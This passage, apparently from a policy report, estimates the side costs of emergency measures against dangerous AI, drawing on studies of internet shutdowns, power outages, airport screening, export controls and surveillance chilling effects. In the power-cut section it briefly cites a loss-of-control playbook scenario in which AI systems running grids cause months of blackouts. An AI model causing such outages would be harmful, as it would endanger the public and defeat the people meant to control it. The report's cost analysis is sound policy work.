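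The hardest problem is separating the effects of a shutdown from those of the crisis around it. Top10VPN put the cost of Iran's January 2026 shutdown at $37.4 million a day. The shutdown took place during protests in which thousands of people died, and many businesses would have closed or lost customers even with the internet on. Top10VPN's formula starts from a normal day's output, so it counts all the lost online business as a cost of the shutdown. A simple comparison of countries with and without shutdowns would have a similar flaw because, as the Internet Society points out, governments do not impose shutdowns at random.

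Internet Society (2025) describes an alternative calculator, NetLoss, which also estimates the effects on unemployment and foreign investment. Its estimates still depend on an accurate list of shutdowns, and Internet Society (2026) reports that deliberate shutdowns are increasingly hard to distinguish from infrastructure failures. Because the data are so poor, the $19.7 billion figure is best read as a rough indication of scale.

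Comparing broad and narrow shutdowns is more useful, because the same method applies to both. Several governments cut off the internet during school exams to prevent cheating, at a total cost of over $140 million in 2025. Jordan instead blocked messaging apps for at most 90 minutes at a time, through a few phone masts near exam centres, and the cost was too small for Top10VPN to include. *The economic cost of network blocking* (Abecassis, Daly and Glickman, 2025), a paper sponsored by the internet company Cloudflare, explains that even narrow blocks can stop lawful services, because many websites share one internet address.

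### The price of a power cut

A government might also try to stop a model by cutting power to the region where it runs. Energy economists measure the cost of outages by the value of lost load, the cost to customers of each megawatt-hour (MWh) of electricity they wanted but did not get. This is far more than the price of the electricity, because a factory without power loses production.

One way to estimate the value of lost load is to ask customers what an outage would cost them. Brattle's *Value of Lost Load Study for the ERCOT Region* (2024) did this in Texas and estimated $35,685 per MWh for a one-hour outage of the whole grid. The state's regulator adopted the figure, according to Utility Dive. *Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment* (2026), a study of weather-related outages, uses a much lower range of $500 to $5,000 per MWh, which it describes as covering published estimates.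 Part of the gap comes from dividing losses by electricity use. Sergici, in *Value of Lost Load (VOLL) Study for the ERCOT Region*, notes that small businesses in Texas expect only moderate losses from an outage but use so little power that their loss per MWh is very high.

Apollo Research's *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) uses the method to estimate the cost of an imagined crisis in which AI systems that run power grids cause blackouts. It assumes that 5% to 15% of electricity demand in the United States and the European Union goes unmet for three months. It values each MWh of unmet demand at $10,000 to $15,000, based on the Texas study's results for outages of 8 to 16 hours. The low case is 82 million MWh at $10,000, or $0.82 trillion (misprinted in the playbook as $0.82 billion). The high case is 246 million MWh at $15,000, or $3.69 trillion. The midpoint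 is $2.26 trillion.

That is the cost of the threat, not of a government's response, but the same method can estimate the cost of a deliberate power cut. Suppose officials cut power to a region with one million customers for 12 hours. If each customer uses 1.2 kilowatts on average, the household figure in the weather study, the region goes without 1,000,000 × 1.2 × 12 = 14.4 million kilowatt-hours, or 14,400 MWh.

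| Value per MWh | Where the value comes from | Cost of the cut | Cost per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | Weather study, low end | $7 million | $7 |
| $5,000 | Weather study, high end | $72 million | $72 |
| $10,000 | Stix and colleagues, low end | $144 million | $144 |
| $15,000 | Stix and colleagues, high end | $216 million | $216 |
| $35,685 | Brattle, one-hour outage | $514 million | $514 |

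The last row is probably too high for a 12-hour cut, because some losses, such as a ruined batch in a factory, happen only once, and a longer outage spreads them over more hours. All the rows leave out the electricity that businesses use. If businesses used twice as much as households, every total would triple.

By Stix and colleagues' figures, one false activation every 50 years would cost an average of about $3 million to $4 million a year. An analyst could enter this amount as q × F in the break-even formula.

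These values become less reliable as the outage gets longer. Customers can estimate what they would lose in an afternoon, but few could do the same for three months of repeated blackouts. Stix and colleagues' estimate, in the trillions, is therefore based on customers' answers about a much shorter outage. The average of $144 per customer also doesn't show how much worse an outage is for some people, such as a patient on a home ventilator.

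### Baggage screening and road deaths

Airport security is the best-known example of a hidden cost. Before September 2001, American airports screened about 5% of checked bags for explosives. Congress then ordered them to screen every bag by the end of 2002, which at most airports meant another queue. In *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures*, Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2007) studied whether the change made people fly less.

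Fear of terrorism also kept people off planes, so comparing passenger numbers before and after the attacks would not separate the effect of screening from that of fear. Blalock and colleagues instead compared airports that started screening at different times. New York's Kennedy airport, for example, began in late October 2002, and Atlanta began around the end of the year. Fear and a weak economy affected passengers at both, so if passenger numbers then fell more at Kennedy, screening was a likely reason.

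Something else might have reduced passenger numbers at Kennedy in the same months, so Blalock and colleagues also looked at passengers who were only changing planes there. These passengers took the same flights, but nobody screened their bags at Kennedy. Their numbers did not fall significantly when screening began, and ticket prices and the number of flights did not change either.

Screening reduced the number of passengers starting their journey at an airport by 6.3%, with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be between about 1% and 11%. At the 50 busiest airports, the fall was about 9% overall and about 16% for trips under 500 miles, where driving is the easiest alternative. A separate calculation gives a similar estimate. If screening added half an hour to a trip and travellers valued their time at $25 an hour, it raised the full cost of a typical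 trip by 3.8%. Earlier research on how travellers respond to cost suggests that this would reduce demand by about 6%.

Blalock and colleagues estimate that screening cost the airlines about $1.1 billion in revenue in the last quarter of 2002. They also estimate that 129 people died on the roads that quarter because they or others drove instead of flying. They calculated the deaths by multiplying 3.2 million lost trips by 2.7 flights per trip and by 15 road deaths per million lost flights.

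The evidence is good for the fall in flying but much weaker for the deaths. Statistical uncertainty about the fall alone gives a range of roughly 30 to 230 deaths. The figure of 15 deaths per million comes from the period after the attacks, when people had other reasons to avoid planes and may have made different kinds of journeys. The calculation also applies the full 6.3% fall to the whole last quarter of 2002, although 33 of the 50 busiest airports are counted in the data as starting screening on 1 January 2003. The estimate is therefore a better fit for a quarter in which every airport was screening.

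Security experts often repeat a larger figure of 500 or more deaths a year, which Mueller and Stewart included in their list of side effects. Schneier (2013) quotes it in *Excess Automobile Deaths as a Result of 9/11* and cites two papers by Blalock and colleagues for it. The figure may simply be the quarterly figure of 129 multiplied by four, which gives 516. If so, it is doubtful, because Blalock and colleagues could not measure the effect beyond the first quarter of 2003 and expected passengers to return as airports made screening more convenient.

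The second of those papers, *Driving fatalities after 9/11*, measures the effect of the threat. Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009) attribute 327 road deaths a month in late 2001, and as many as 2,300 in total, to travellers' reaction to the attacks. Another version of the abstract gives 344 a month and about 2,170 in total. Most of these deaths cannot be a side effect of baggage screening, which had barely begun. Counting them as one would exaggerate the harm from screening several times over.

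Much of the side effect was also avoidable. By the end of 2003, seven airports had put the scanners on the conveyor belts behind the check-in desk, so passengers handed over their bags as before and did not have to wait. *An assessment of the impacts of inspection time*, a simulation of travel on selected routes, estimates that airlines would have 32% of the market if inspections took two hours and 49% if they took ten minutes. It also suggests that cutting inspections from twenty minutes to ten would make little difference.

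Governments could deliberately stagger the start of a new duty to monitor AI models or check cloud customers. If the duty applied to some providers six months before others, researchers could compare how many customers each group lost. This would work for standing capabilities but not for a shutdown order, which officials would issue to everyone at once in an emergency.

### Export controls and American suppliers

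Export controls are the closest of these measures to current AI policy, since the US government already uses them to keep advanced chips from China. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, measured what the controls cost American companies by examining what happened to suppliers when the Commerce Department put one of their Chinese customers on a restricted list. Many of the suppliers make electronics or industrial machinery, but the study covers all kinds of goods, not just chips.

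In the 20 days after the announcement, the share prices of affected suppliers fell by 2.5% relative to what market movements would predict. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value. Crosignani and colleagues multiply this by 156 suppliers for a total of about $130 billion.

This figure measures a fall in what investors think companies are worth, which reflects expected profits over many years, so it isn't directly comparable with a yearly loss of output such as Top10VPN's $19.7 billion. Investors can also be wrong. And news that Washington has restricted a large Chinese company may make them expect Chinese retaliation or a wider conflict, so part of the fall may come from the rivalry rather than the export control.

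The company accounts provide better evidence on this point. Crosignani and colleagues compare each affected supplier with companies of similar size in the same industry that also sold to China, but not to a restricted customer, so tension between the two countries should hurt both groups. Over the next three years, the affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their workforce by 6.6% relative to the others, while their investment did not change significantly. Banks also charged them higher interest.

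Suppliers gave up more business than the law required. They became more likely to end relations with Chinese customers who were not on any list, and they took on fewer new Chinese customers. Crosignani and colleagues think the suppliers feared that these customers would pass goods on to a restricted company. One-sided penalties had a similar effect in June 2026, when Anthropic switched off its models for Americans too.

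The suppliers did not replace the lost customers with American or allied ones within three years. The restricted Chinese companies adapted more easily, because they found new suppliers in China and their existing suppliers in other countries sold more. A control that mainly moves purchases from one seller to another does little to reduce a threat, so these shifts affect the benefit of export controls as well as their cost.

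The losses also reach people who have no part in the trade, such as savers who own mutual funds. Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli find in *Navigating Geopolitical Risk* that American mutual funds holding shares in affected suppliers had lower and more volatile returns.

Fukao, Hayakawa and colleagues matched controlled products with trade records for 2017 to 2021 and compared American exports to China with exports to other countries. They did not find the effect they had expected from export controls. This could be consistent with the evidence of harm to suppliers, because a ban on selling to one company can badly hurt its suppliers without showing up in national exports of a whole class of product, especially if exporters can still get licences.

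Crosignani and colleagues' share-price data end in 2022, so they provide little evidence about the much broader chip controls since then. Only projections exist for a wider break with China. Long (2025) uses an economic model in *Decoupling Risks* to estimate that American companies would lose about $77 billion in chip sales in the first year of a complete and sudden separation. Long's think tank, ITIF, wants controls kept to a minimum, and the model can't be tested against a real case because no such separation has happened.

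None of these studies measures whether the controls made anyone safer. That gap matters because, in the theoretical model in *Technology, Geopolitics, and Trade*, the US government has no reason to impose controls if it cares only about consumption, but does if it also gives weight to national security.

### From partial events to a national shutdown

Multiplying the cost of a local event by a country's population overstates some losses, because other companies gain what one company loses. In Long's model, foreign chipmakers gain most of the $77 billion that American companies lose, including $21 billion in South Korea and $15 billion in the European Union. A cost to the United States can therefore be much larger than the cost to the world.

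For a shutdown, multiplying up the cost of a partial outage is more likely to give too low a figure than too high a one. People in a partial outage can usually turn to something that still works. Travellers who disliked airport queues could drive, and Ugandans under a social media block could use a VPN. After a power cut in one region, repair crews can come from the next. A nationwide shutdown removes many of these alternatives at once, so the hundredth region to lose service may suffer far more than the first.

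The estimated cost of a national internet shutdown in the United States depends heavily on how much of the economy is assumed to stop. American output was about $29 trillion in 2024, or $80 billion a day. If 10% of it depended directly on the internet, a Brookings-style formula would put the cost at $8 billion a day, and losses would reach the $50 billion assumed earlier for a false activation in about six days. But the formula assumes that the other 90% of the economy carries on as usual, which supermarkets, for example, could hardly do without card payments or a way to order stock. If the whole economy stopped, the cost would be $80 billion a day, and losses would reach $50 billion in 15 hours. The true cost probably lies between the two, but data from Uganda or Myanmar cannot show where, because their economies rely on online services in different ways.

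Switching off AI models but leaving the internet running would presumably cost less than an internet shutdown, at least while companies can still do the models' work by other means. Nobody has measured this cost for a whole country. It will rise quickly as companies hand over more work to AI and lose the staff who know how to do that work themselves.

Some effects appear only when a shutdown is large. In July 2026, a power line fault in northern Virginia disconnected data centres that were drawing more than 3 gigawatts. The sudden drop in demand raised the voltage across the region until operators restored normal conditions, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026). A similar fault in 2024 had disconnected half as much demand. Officials could cause the same problem by ordering many data centres to switch off at once, and households that had never used the AI models might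 lose power if the grid operator had no warning.

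## Experiments and surveys on surveillance and civil liberties

The cost estimates for shutdowns and screening leave out lost privacy and what people decide not to say or read, because these have no market price. Researchers study these losses through records of what people search for, evidence from regions that were once heavily surveilled, and experiments and surveys. Most of this work is about monitoring people, so it is a better guide to the harm from scanning chatbot conversations than from tracking AI chips.

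### Searches and reading after the Snowden disclosures

On 6 June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had leaked. Some described PRISM, a programme through which the US National Security Agency (NSA) obtained data from technology companies such as Google and Microsoft. PRISM had been running for years, but most people learned of it that month. If they then avoided lawful topics, that would be evidence of a chilling effect.

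American courts have been sceptical of chilling effects. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, recounts that the Supreme Court refused in 1972 to treat a merely subjective chill as an injury, and in 2013 dismissed similar fears as too speculative. These effects are hard to demonstrate because nobody can directly observe a search that a person decided not to make.

*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2015) used weekly Google data from 2013 for 282 search terms in the United States and its ten largest trading partners. Some terms came from a Department of Homeland Security list of words that officials track on social media, some were embarrassing, and others were popular that year. Nearly 6,000 people each rated one term for how likely it was to get them into trouble with the government, a friend or others. Marthews and Tucker compared how searches for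 riskier and safer terms changed after 6 June.

Google's index of searches fell by roughly 10% for terms that raters considered more likely to cause trouble with the government. The same comparison for June 2012 showed no such fall, so the time of year does not explain it. The size of the fall is less certain. In a letter that Wittes (2014) published as *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, Tucker had put the fall in American searches at about 5%. Tucker expected to find no effect, while Marthews, who ran a privacy advocacy group, thought there might be one.

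Lumley (2014), in *Who's afraid of the NSA?*, pointed out that searches for other privacy-sensitive terms had fallen too. Lumley wrote that either something else caused the fall or people were worried about the NSA seeing their searches for pornography. The 2015 version of Marthews and Tucker's paper partly answers this objection. When they considered trouble with the government and trouble with a friend together, American searches fell only for terms that might cause trouble with the government. In the other countries, searches also fell for terms that might cause trouble with a friend, so Lumley's objection still applies there.

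Some people may have moved their sensitive searches to another service. DuckDuckGo, a search engine that advertises its privacy, had only 0.4% as much traffic as Google at the end of 2013, but sensitive searches are also a small share of all searches, so switching to it could account for part of the fall. This is hard to check because Google's index doesn't give the number of searches.

Penney studied views of 48 English Wikipedia articles instead of searches. The articles covered topics from the terrorism section of the same government list, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", and were opened 81 million times between January 2012 and August 2014. Penney fitted one trend line to the months before the disclosures and another to the months after, and measured the gap between the lines in June 2013. Wars in Gaza had caused huge peaks in views of the article on Hamas, so Penney also ran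 the analysis without that article. Comparison groups show how much of the fall was specific to terrorism.

| Articles | Immediate fall in views, June 2013 |
|---|---|
| 48 on terrorism | 34% |
| 47 on terrorism, without Hamas | 24% |
| 30 that raters found most sensitive | 26% |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% |
| 23 on domestic security agencies and related subjects | 19% |
| 34 on infrastructure | 2% |

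Most of the 24% fall could therefore reflect a general decline in Wikipedia reading. The security articles are also a problem for Penney's interpretation, because views of them fell by 19% even though readers had little reason to fear looking up a government agency. Penney calls this fall statistically insignificant, but the paper reports a p-value of 0.01, which is significant by the usual standard. The contrast between the two groups was clearer when Penney adjusted for the tendency of neighbouring months to resemble each other. Views of the sensitive articles then showed a fall of 25%, and views of the security articles showed no significant change.

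### The dispute over the Wikipedia result

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, sued the NSA and used an analysis by Penney as evidence. The Justice Department hired a statistician, Alan Salzberg, to examine it. *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019) objected that Penney's model assumes a break in June 2013 instead of estimating when the change began. A break also seems to appear if the model places it one month earlier. Total views of the 47 articles in the analysis peaked in April 2013, the month of the Boston Marathon bombing, which sent readers to the articles on jihad and ammonium nitrate, a chemical used in explosives.

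Salzberg also found that only two of the 48 articles had their highest monthly views in May 2013, while 35 had peaked earlier. This is weaker evidence against a chilling effect than it may appear, because the article on Nigeria, for example, gets the most views when Nigeria is in the news, and fear could still have reduced its readership in June 2013. Another objection, that only half of the monthly figures lie within Penney's 95% confidence interval, seems mistaken, because such an interval shows the uncertainty about a trend line and does not have to contain 95% of the monthly figures.

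The Boston bombing is the more serious objection. Penney (2019), in *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney*, answered that views of the four most sensitive articles, on improvised explosive devices, dirty bombs, car bombs and ammonium nitrate, all rose until June 2013 and then fell. The articles that Salzberg had displayed, on Pakistan, Iran, Nigeria and Afghanistan, worried raters much less. But people would look up explosives after a bombing and then gradually lose interest, so the bombing could also explain the pattern.

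In the Google study, Marthews and Tucker repeated their analysis using only the five weeks before and the five weeks after 6 June, which excludes the bombing and the two weeks that followed it. The fall in the United States was about as large as in the full-year analysis, though the estimate was less precise. Some chilling effect in the United States therefore seems likely, even if the Wikipedia figures exaggerate its size.

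How long the drop in views lasted is unclear. Penney raised the possibility of a permanent decline, but the original data end in August 2014. Salzberg found that in many months between 2015 and 2018, average views were back near their earlier peaks. These later figures make a permanent decline less plausible, but they do not show that readers had stopped worrying, because they come from a different counting service and the Paris attacks of November 2015 raised interest in terrorism. In a later book chapter, *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, Penney still calls the findings clear and compelling evidence, which is a stronger claim than this record supports.

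A percentage fall also does not show how much harm people suffered. Suppose people ask chatbots a million lawful questions a year about dangerous pathogens, and monitoring reduces the number by 10%. Many of the 100,000 missing questions would have come from idle curiosity, but one might have helped a nurse recognise a rare infection. Some people may have found their answer in a library instead. To estimate the harm, researchers would have to know why people wanted the information and what they did without it.

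### Speaking out after a reminder of surveillance

In an experiment, researchers choose at random who hears about surveillance, so a bombing in the news can't explain a difference between the groups. Elizabeth Stoycheff, a professor at Wayne State University, used this approach in *Under Surveillance* (2016) to study the "spiral of silence", people's tendency to keep quiet when they think most others disagree with them. According to Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds*, Stoycheff showed 255 participants an invented Facebook post about American airstrikes against the Islamic State group in Iraq and studied how a reminder of surveillance affected their willingness to speak out.

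The effect depended on what participants thought of surveillance. Those who supported it became more willing to speak when they believed they were in the majority and less willing when they believed they were in the minority. Those who merely tolerated it reacted the same way, but less strongly. Together these two groups made up most of the sample.

Surveillance could therefore change which opinions people express without greatly changing how many comments they write. Studies that count total searches or page views would miss this kind of harm. The result also means people who approve of a monitoring programme can still censor themselves because of it.

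The main weakness is that participants only said what they would do about an invented post. The sample was also small for such a detailed finding. If the 255 participants were split evenly into six groups, by whether they saw the reminder and which of three attitudes to surveillance they held, each group would have about 42 people. Stoycheff randomly assigned who saw the reminder but not who supported surveillance, so some other difference between supporters and opponents may explain their reactions.

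A larger experiment supports the general finding. Festic, Büchi and colleagues studied 827 people over six weeks and published their analysis plan beforehand. At 19 points, they randomly assigned each participant either to read about the automated collection of data on people's online activity or not. The same people felt less comfortable sharing opinions and looking for information online after reading about it than when they had not. However, people who feel less comfortable may still communicate as they did before.

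Chilling effects also depend on the kind of government action. In *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, Penney compared people's responses to several imagined situations, including an anti-cyberbullying law and surveillance by companies. Government surveillance and legal notices addressed to the person had the greatest effects. This suggests that a warning letter to one AI researcher could deter that person more than a general announcement that officials monitor AI models. The announcement could still do more harm overall, because it would reach far more people.

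### Trust and income after the Stasi

These experiments lasted weeks at most, and the Snowden studies followed people's behaviour for little more than a year. Economists have studied effects over decades in East Germany, where the secret police, the Stasi, relied heavily on informers who reported on neighbours and colleagues. *The impact of online surveillance on behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2017) notes that even with these informers, the state managed to keep files on only a little more than a third of its people.

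Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, asked whether places with more Stasi informers did worse after German reunification in 1990. They compared only neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border, because the Stasi may have recruited more informers where people were already distrustful or the economy was already weak.

Each district had its own Stasi office, and some offices recruited more heavily than others. Two counties a few miles apart but in different districts could therefore have similar people and industries but different numbers of informers per inhabitant. Lichter and colleagues also used a statistical method to separate differences caused by district policy from those caused by local conditions.

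After reunification, people from counties with more informers trusted one another and institutions less. They also had lower incomes and more unemployment, and were less likely to be self-employed. A plausible reason is that people who have learned to suspect their colleagues are slower to lend money, form partnerships or take a chance on a stranger. The economic losses show that damage to privacy and trust can eventually reduce output, although a study of the first few years might not detect the effect.

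The comparison assumes that the districts did not differ in other important ways at the border. If a district that recruited many informers also invested less in its factories, the lower investment would explain part of the later difference in income. The study also compares heavier surveillance with lighter surveillance, since every East German county had informers.

The Stasi used the information it collected to ruin careers and imprison people. Software that scans messages for instructions on making a pathogen would not turn neighbours into informers, and in a country with independent courts, officials would find it harder to punish lawful opinions. The study is therefore a poor basis for predicting the side effects of AI monitoring in a democracy. It is more relevant to assessing the harm from misuse, because it shows that the harm from a repressive surveillance system can persist long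 after the system is gone.

### What people say they would give up

Surveys are the easiest way to find out how people feel about a measure that no government has yet used. They can also detect harms that don't appear in search records, such as the unease of someone who keeps searching as before.

After the Snowden disclosures, people's accounts of their own behaviour broadly agreed with the search data. Pew Research Center found that 11% had avoided search terms they thought might attract scrutiny, and 13% had avoided certain terms in online communications. Marthews and Tucker cite a survey by the writers' organisation PEN in which 28% of the members who replied said they had censored themselves. The 11% does not confirm the 10% fall in searches, because each person may have given up anywhere from one search to hundreds.

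Opinions about the surveillance programmes correspond less closely to this avoidance of sensitive topics. In July 2013, 50% of Americans approved of the programmes and 44% disapproved, according to an earlier Pew survey that Marthews and Tucker cite. By January 2014, 53% disapproved. If Stoycheff's result holds more widely, some of the people who avoided sensitive topics also approved of the programmes.

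The economists Athey, Catalini and Tucker, quoted by InsideSources, found that people express a strong preference for privacy when they give up nothing by doing so, but readily hand over private data for a small reward. This is a good reason to distrust a survey that asks only whether privacy matters. It does not show that people care little about privacy from the government, since someone who gives a shop an email address for a discount has not agreed to let the police read their messages.

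Better surveys make people choose between civil liberties and other goods. In *Sacrificing Civil Liberties to Reduce Terrorism Risks*, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2003) asked Harvard law students about measures such as profiling airline passengers, or selecting some for extra checks because of characteristics such as ethnicity. More students supported profiling when it would save other passengers more time. They were therefore weighing equal treatment against other goods, even when the other good was only time. Law students surveyed soon after the attacks of September 2001 are not typical of the public, so the direction of this result is more informative than the level of support.

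*Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues, 2023) used surveys of more than 370,000 people in 15 countries during the COVID-19 pandemic. Many respondents were willing to give up some liberties for better public health. People more exposed to health risks were more willing, while economically disadvantaged people were less willing. Willingness declined as the pandemic went on and then levelled off.

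New information also changed people's answers, so one poll can't establish a lasting public preference. In the week after an AI-enabled attack, a majority might support monitoring that the same people would reject a year later. This is another reason to give such monitoring an expiry date.

### Turning survey answers into a value

A choice experiment can produce the money value that the TSA said it lacked for airport scanners. Researchers offer people pairs of policies that differ in several ways, such as the risk of an attack and how long the government keeps their messages. The researchers can work out from many choices how much extra safety makes up for a given loss of privacy.

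Suppose that the average person would accept five years' storage of their chatbot conversations only if it lowered their risk of death by at least 1 in 10,000. If they value their life at $10 million, roughly the figure American regulators use, that reduction is worth $1,000 to them. They therefore value the lost privacy at about $1,000, or $200 a year, which is far more than the $10 a year that would cancel the net benefit of the hypothetical monitoring scheme discussed earlier.

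This estimate depends on how well people understand small risks. If respondents would have given the same answer about a risk reduction of 1 in 100,000, the same calculation would give a value of only $20 a year for their privacy. Researchers can test for this problem by giving different groups different risk figures. If the answers barely change, the survey has measured a general attitude to privacy rather than its dollar value.

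People also tend to ask for more money to give up something they have than they would pay to obtain it. They will therefore probably put a higher value on private messaging when asked how much compensation they would want for losing it than when asked what they would pay to keep it. The compensation question fits better if people have a right to private correspondence, because they should not have to pay the government to keep it.

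### Questions about monitoring and shutting down AI

In a 2025 survey of Americans by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a research foundation, 80% said the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly. 9% preferred to develop AI as fast as possible even if this meant fewer rules.

The survey question mentions one drawback, slower development, and leaves out most of the side effects of monitoring and shutdowns. A respondent could want safety rules and still object to officials reading private conversations or switching off a model that a local hospital used. The 80% figure is therefore evidence that respondents support regulation in general, not that they consent to a particular power.

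Small changes in a question about shutdowns could matter a great deal. These two invented questions describe the same law:

- Should the government be able to switch off an AI system that is attacking the power grid?
- Should the government be able to order a company to switch off an AI system used by millions of people if officials believe that it may be dangerous?

The first question presents the threat as certain and doesn't mention the people who would lose a service. The second mentions those users and allows for error, but it leaves out what might happen if officials waited. A fairer question would give the chance that officials are wrong, the likely length of the outage and the harm that a shutdown could prevent. Researchers could vary these facts at random to see which ones change people's minds. They might find, for example, that people accept a two-day outage but not a power that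 officials can use without a judge's approval.

Penney's raters answered differently depending on the situation in the question, even when the topic stayed the same. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their chance of getting into trouble for reading about the 48 terrorism topics at 1.95 on average, and their chance of avoiding those topics if they knew the government was monitoring people online at 2.62. Someone who asked only about trouble would have underestimated how many people might change their behaviour.

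### Majority support and harm to minorities

Even a carefully worded poll shows only how many people accept a measure, and those people may not be the ones it harms. O'Neal (2015), reviewing studies of surveillance after September 2001, writes that certain groups made substantial changes to how they worked and lived. Penney's article for Slate, *Whose Speech Is Chilled by Surveillance?* (2017), reports that women and young people are affected more than others. Alsan and colleagues' finding that economically disadvantaged people are less willing to give up their liberties raises a similar concern, since a national majority can outvote them.

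Votes also don't measure how strongly people are affected. Suppose monitoring gives 900 residents of a town extra safety worth $5 a year each, while repeated false suspicion does $100 of harm a year to each of the other 100. The measure would win a vote by nine to one, although it does $10,000 of harm for $4,500 of benefit. If the extra safety were worth $20 each, the total benefit would exceed the harm, but the 100 could still object, as Waldron does, that they are losing liberty for other people's security.

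A survey can reveal this problem if it includes enough people from the groups that monitoring is likely to flag. A national sample of 1,000 would include about ten members of a group that makes up 1% of the population, too few for reliable conclusions. For AI monitoring, such groups might include microbiology students, security researchers and people who write in a language that the software handles badly. Researchers would have to recruit extra participants from each group and report each group's answers separately.

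Surveys can help a government choose between measures and find out who objects, but they can't replace the protection that courts give to individuals, even when most of an affected group supports a measure. Most microbiology students, for example, might accept monitoring because they think it prevents attacks, but a student whom investigators wrongly accuse still needs a way to appeal.

### From monitoring people to monitoring computing power

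The findings on Google searches probably carry over best to monitoring of chatbot conversations. In both cases, people type questions into a company's service and may fear that an official will misread them. The effect could well be larger for chatbots, because people tell them about their health, relationships and work in more detail than they tell a search engine. But people who have grown used to constant data collection may react less than people did to the surveillance revelations of 2013.

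The chilling effect depends on what people believe about the monitoring, and their beliefs may be wrong. The Homeland Security list included harmless words such as "agriculture". If a government explained that its software looks only for detailed help with making weapons, and immediately deletes everything else, lawful users would have less reason to avoid whole subjects. But an overly detailed explanation would help plotters rephrase their questions. Keeping the programme secret would avoid the chilling effect only until someone disclosed it, and in the meantime the public could not object to it.

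Location checks on AI chips mostly reveal information about organisations, so the studies of Wikipedia readers and Facebook users don't give a good estimate of the harm these checks do. Applying a 10% fall to the checks would be a mistake.

Companies may still change their behaviour for commercial and legal reasons. Marthews and Tucker cite a survey in which 56% of the non-American members of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, said that the PRISM disclosures made them less likely to use an American cloud service. The survey measured intentions rather than lost sales, but it suggests that foreign customers could also react to monitoring of rented computing power. AI developers are more comparable to the American suppliers that dropped Chinese customers they could lawfully have kept than to people reading an encyclopedia.

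A rule that makes laboratories record who runs each large experiment formally regulates computing power, but it also creates a record of what individual researchers are working on. Some researchers might therefore avoid legitimate work on dangerous capabilities, including the safety tests that the government wants. The government could check for this effect by applying the rule to some laboratories before others. If those under the rule began fewer safety studies, the government could let laboratories keep the names themselves and give officials access only during an investigation.

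## Official reviews of surveillance and cyber programmes

Outside researchers can measure how a surveillance programme changes what people search for, as they did after the Snowden disclosures, but they can't find out whether it caught anyone. That evidence is in secret records that few reviewers have read. In the United States, the main reviewer is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), which Congress made an independent agency in 2007. It can examine classified material, and at most three of its five members can belong to the same party.

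### Bulk telephone records

For years the NSA collected records of most Americans' phone calls under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, including who had called whom but not what anyone said. After Snowden revealed the programme in 2013, the intelligence agencies listed 54 counterterrorism successes to which this programme or another, Section 702, had contributed, but only 12 of them involved the phone records.

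For its *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014), PCLOB examined those 12 cases in depth, asking what the records had achieved in each one and whether investigators could have got the same result by requesting only particular suspects' records. Some cases appear in more than one row of the table.

| What the records could do | Cases | What the board found |
|---|---|---|
| Show that a foreign suspect or plot had no American contacts | 5 | Saved investigators from following false leads |
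| Add or confirm details about known suspects | 7 | Nearly always repeated what the FBI had learned by other means |
| Help rank urgent leads quickly | 4 | Did not help to stop an attack |
| Identify an unknown suspect | 1 | The FBI might have found the suspect anyway |
| Reveal that a known suspect had entered the country | 0 | – |
| Uncover a plot | 0 | – |
| Disrupt a plot | 0 | – |

Officials often cited the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway. The NSA was monitoring an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan when it intercepted emails from someone in the United States who urgently wanted advice on mixing explosives. The FBI traced the emails to Najibullah Zazi, who lived near Denver, and followed him to New York. Zazi abandoned the plan when he learned of the investigation. The phone records produced only one concrete result, a previously unknown number for an accomplice whom the FBI had already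 connected to the plot.

The programme's best case began in 2007, when the NSA noticed an indirect link between a Somali number it was tracking and a number in San Diego. The FBI reopened an old investigation of Basaaly Moalin, who used the San Diego number. In 2013 a court convicted Moalin and three others of sending money to the terrorist group al-Shabaab. But the board doubted that the NSA had needed everyone's records to find the link, because the agency had started from one known number.

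The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. This is strong evidence against the programme, because the agencies had chosen the cases and presumably included their best ones. The Justice Department's inspector general reached a similar conclusion about the FBI's use of Section 215. Agents could not identify any major case developments that came from the records, according to EPIC's *Watchdog Report Shows Wiretap Powers Ineffective* (2016).

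Two of the five board members disagreed with the recommendation to end the programme. One of them, Rachel Brand, argued that judging a preventive programme requires a longer view than asking whether it has already stopped an attack. This is a fair point about rare threats, since a programme to detect AI-aided pandemics might well go decades without a success. But people could use the same argument to defend a programme that will never work. A programme's supporters should at least be able to describe a realistic plot that it would catch and a targeted request would miss.

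### The successor programme

In 2015 Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. Phone companies kept the records instead, and the NSA could request those of a suspect and the suspect's direct contacts. PCLOB reviewed this programme too. By the time the board finished, the NSA had suspended the programme and decommissioned the equipment, according to a statement PCLOB published from its chairman, Adam Klein.

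The programme contributed to 15 intelligence reports between 2015 and 2019, but only two gave the FBI information it did not already have (Setzer, 2020, *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report*). One of these led agents to vet a person and take no further action. The programme as a whole yielded one significant investigation. The New York Times reported in February 2020 that the programme had cost $100 million, or $50 million for each report with new information.

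The narrower law did not prevent errors. In 2018 the NSA announced that phone companies had sent it some records it had no authority to receive. It could not reliably separate these from the lawful ones, so it began deleting all the records it had collected under the programme since 2015. An AI monitoring programme that relied on developers to select and send suspicious conversations could have the same problem, even if officials and developers acted in good faith.

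### The case for Section 702

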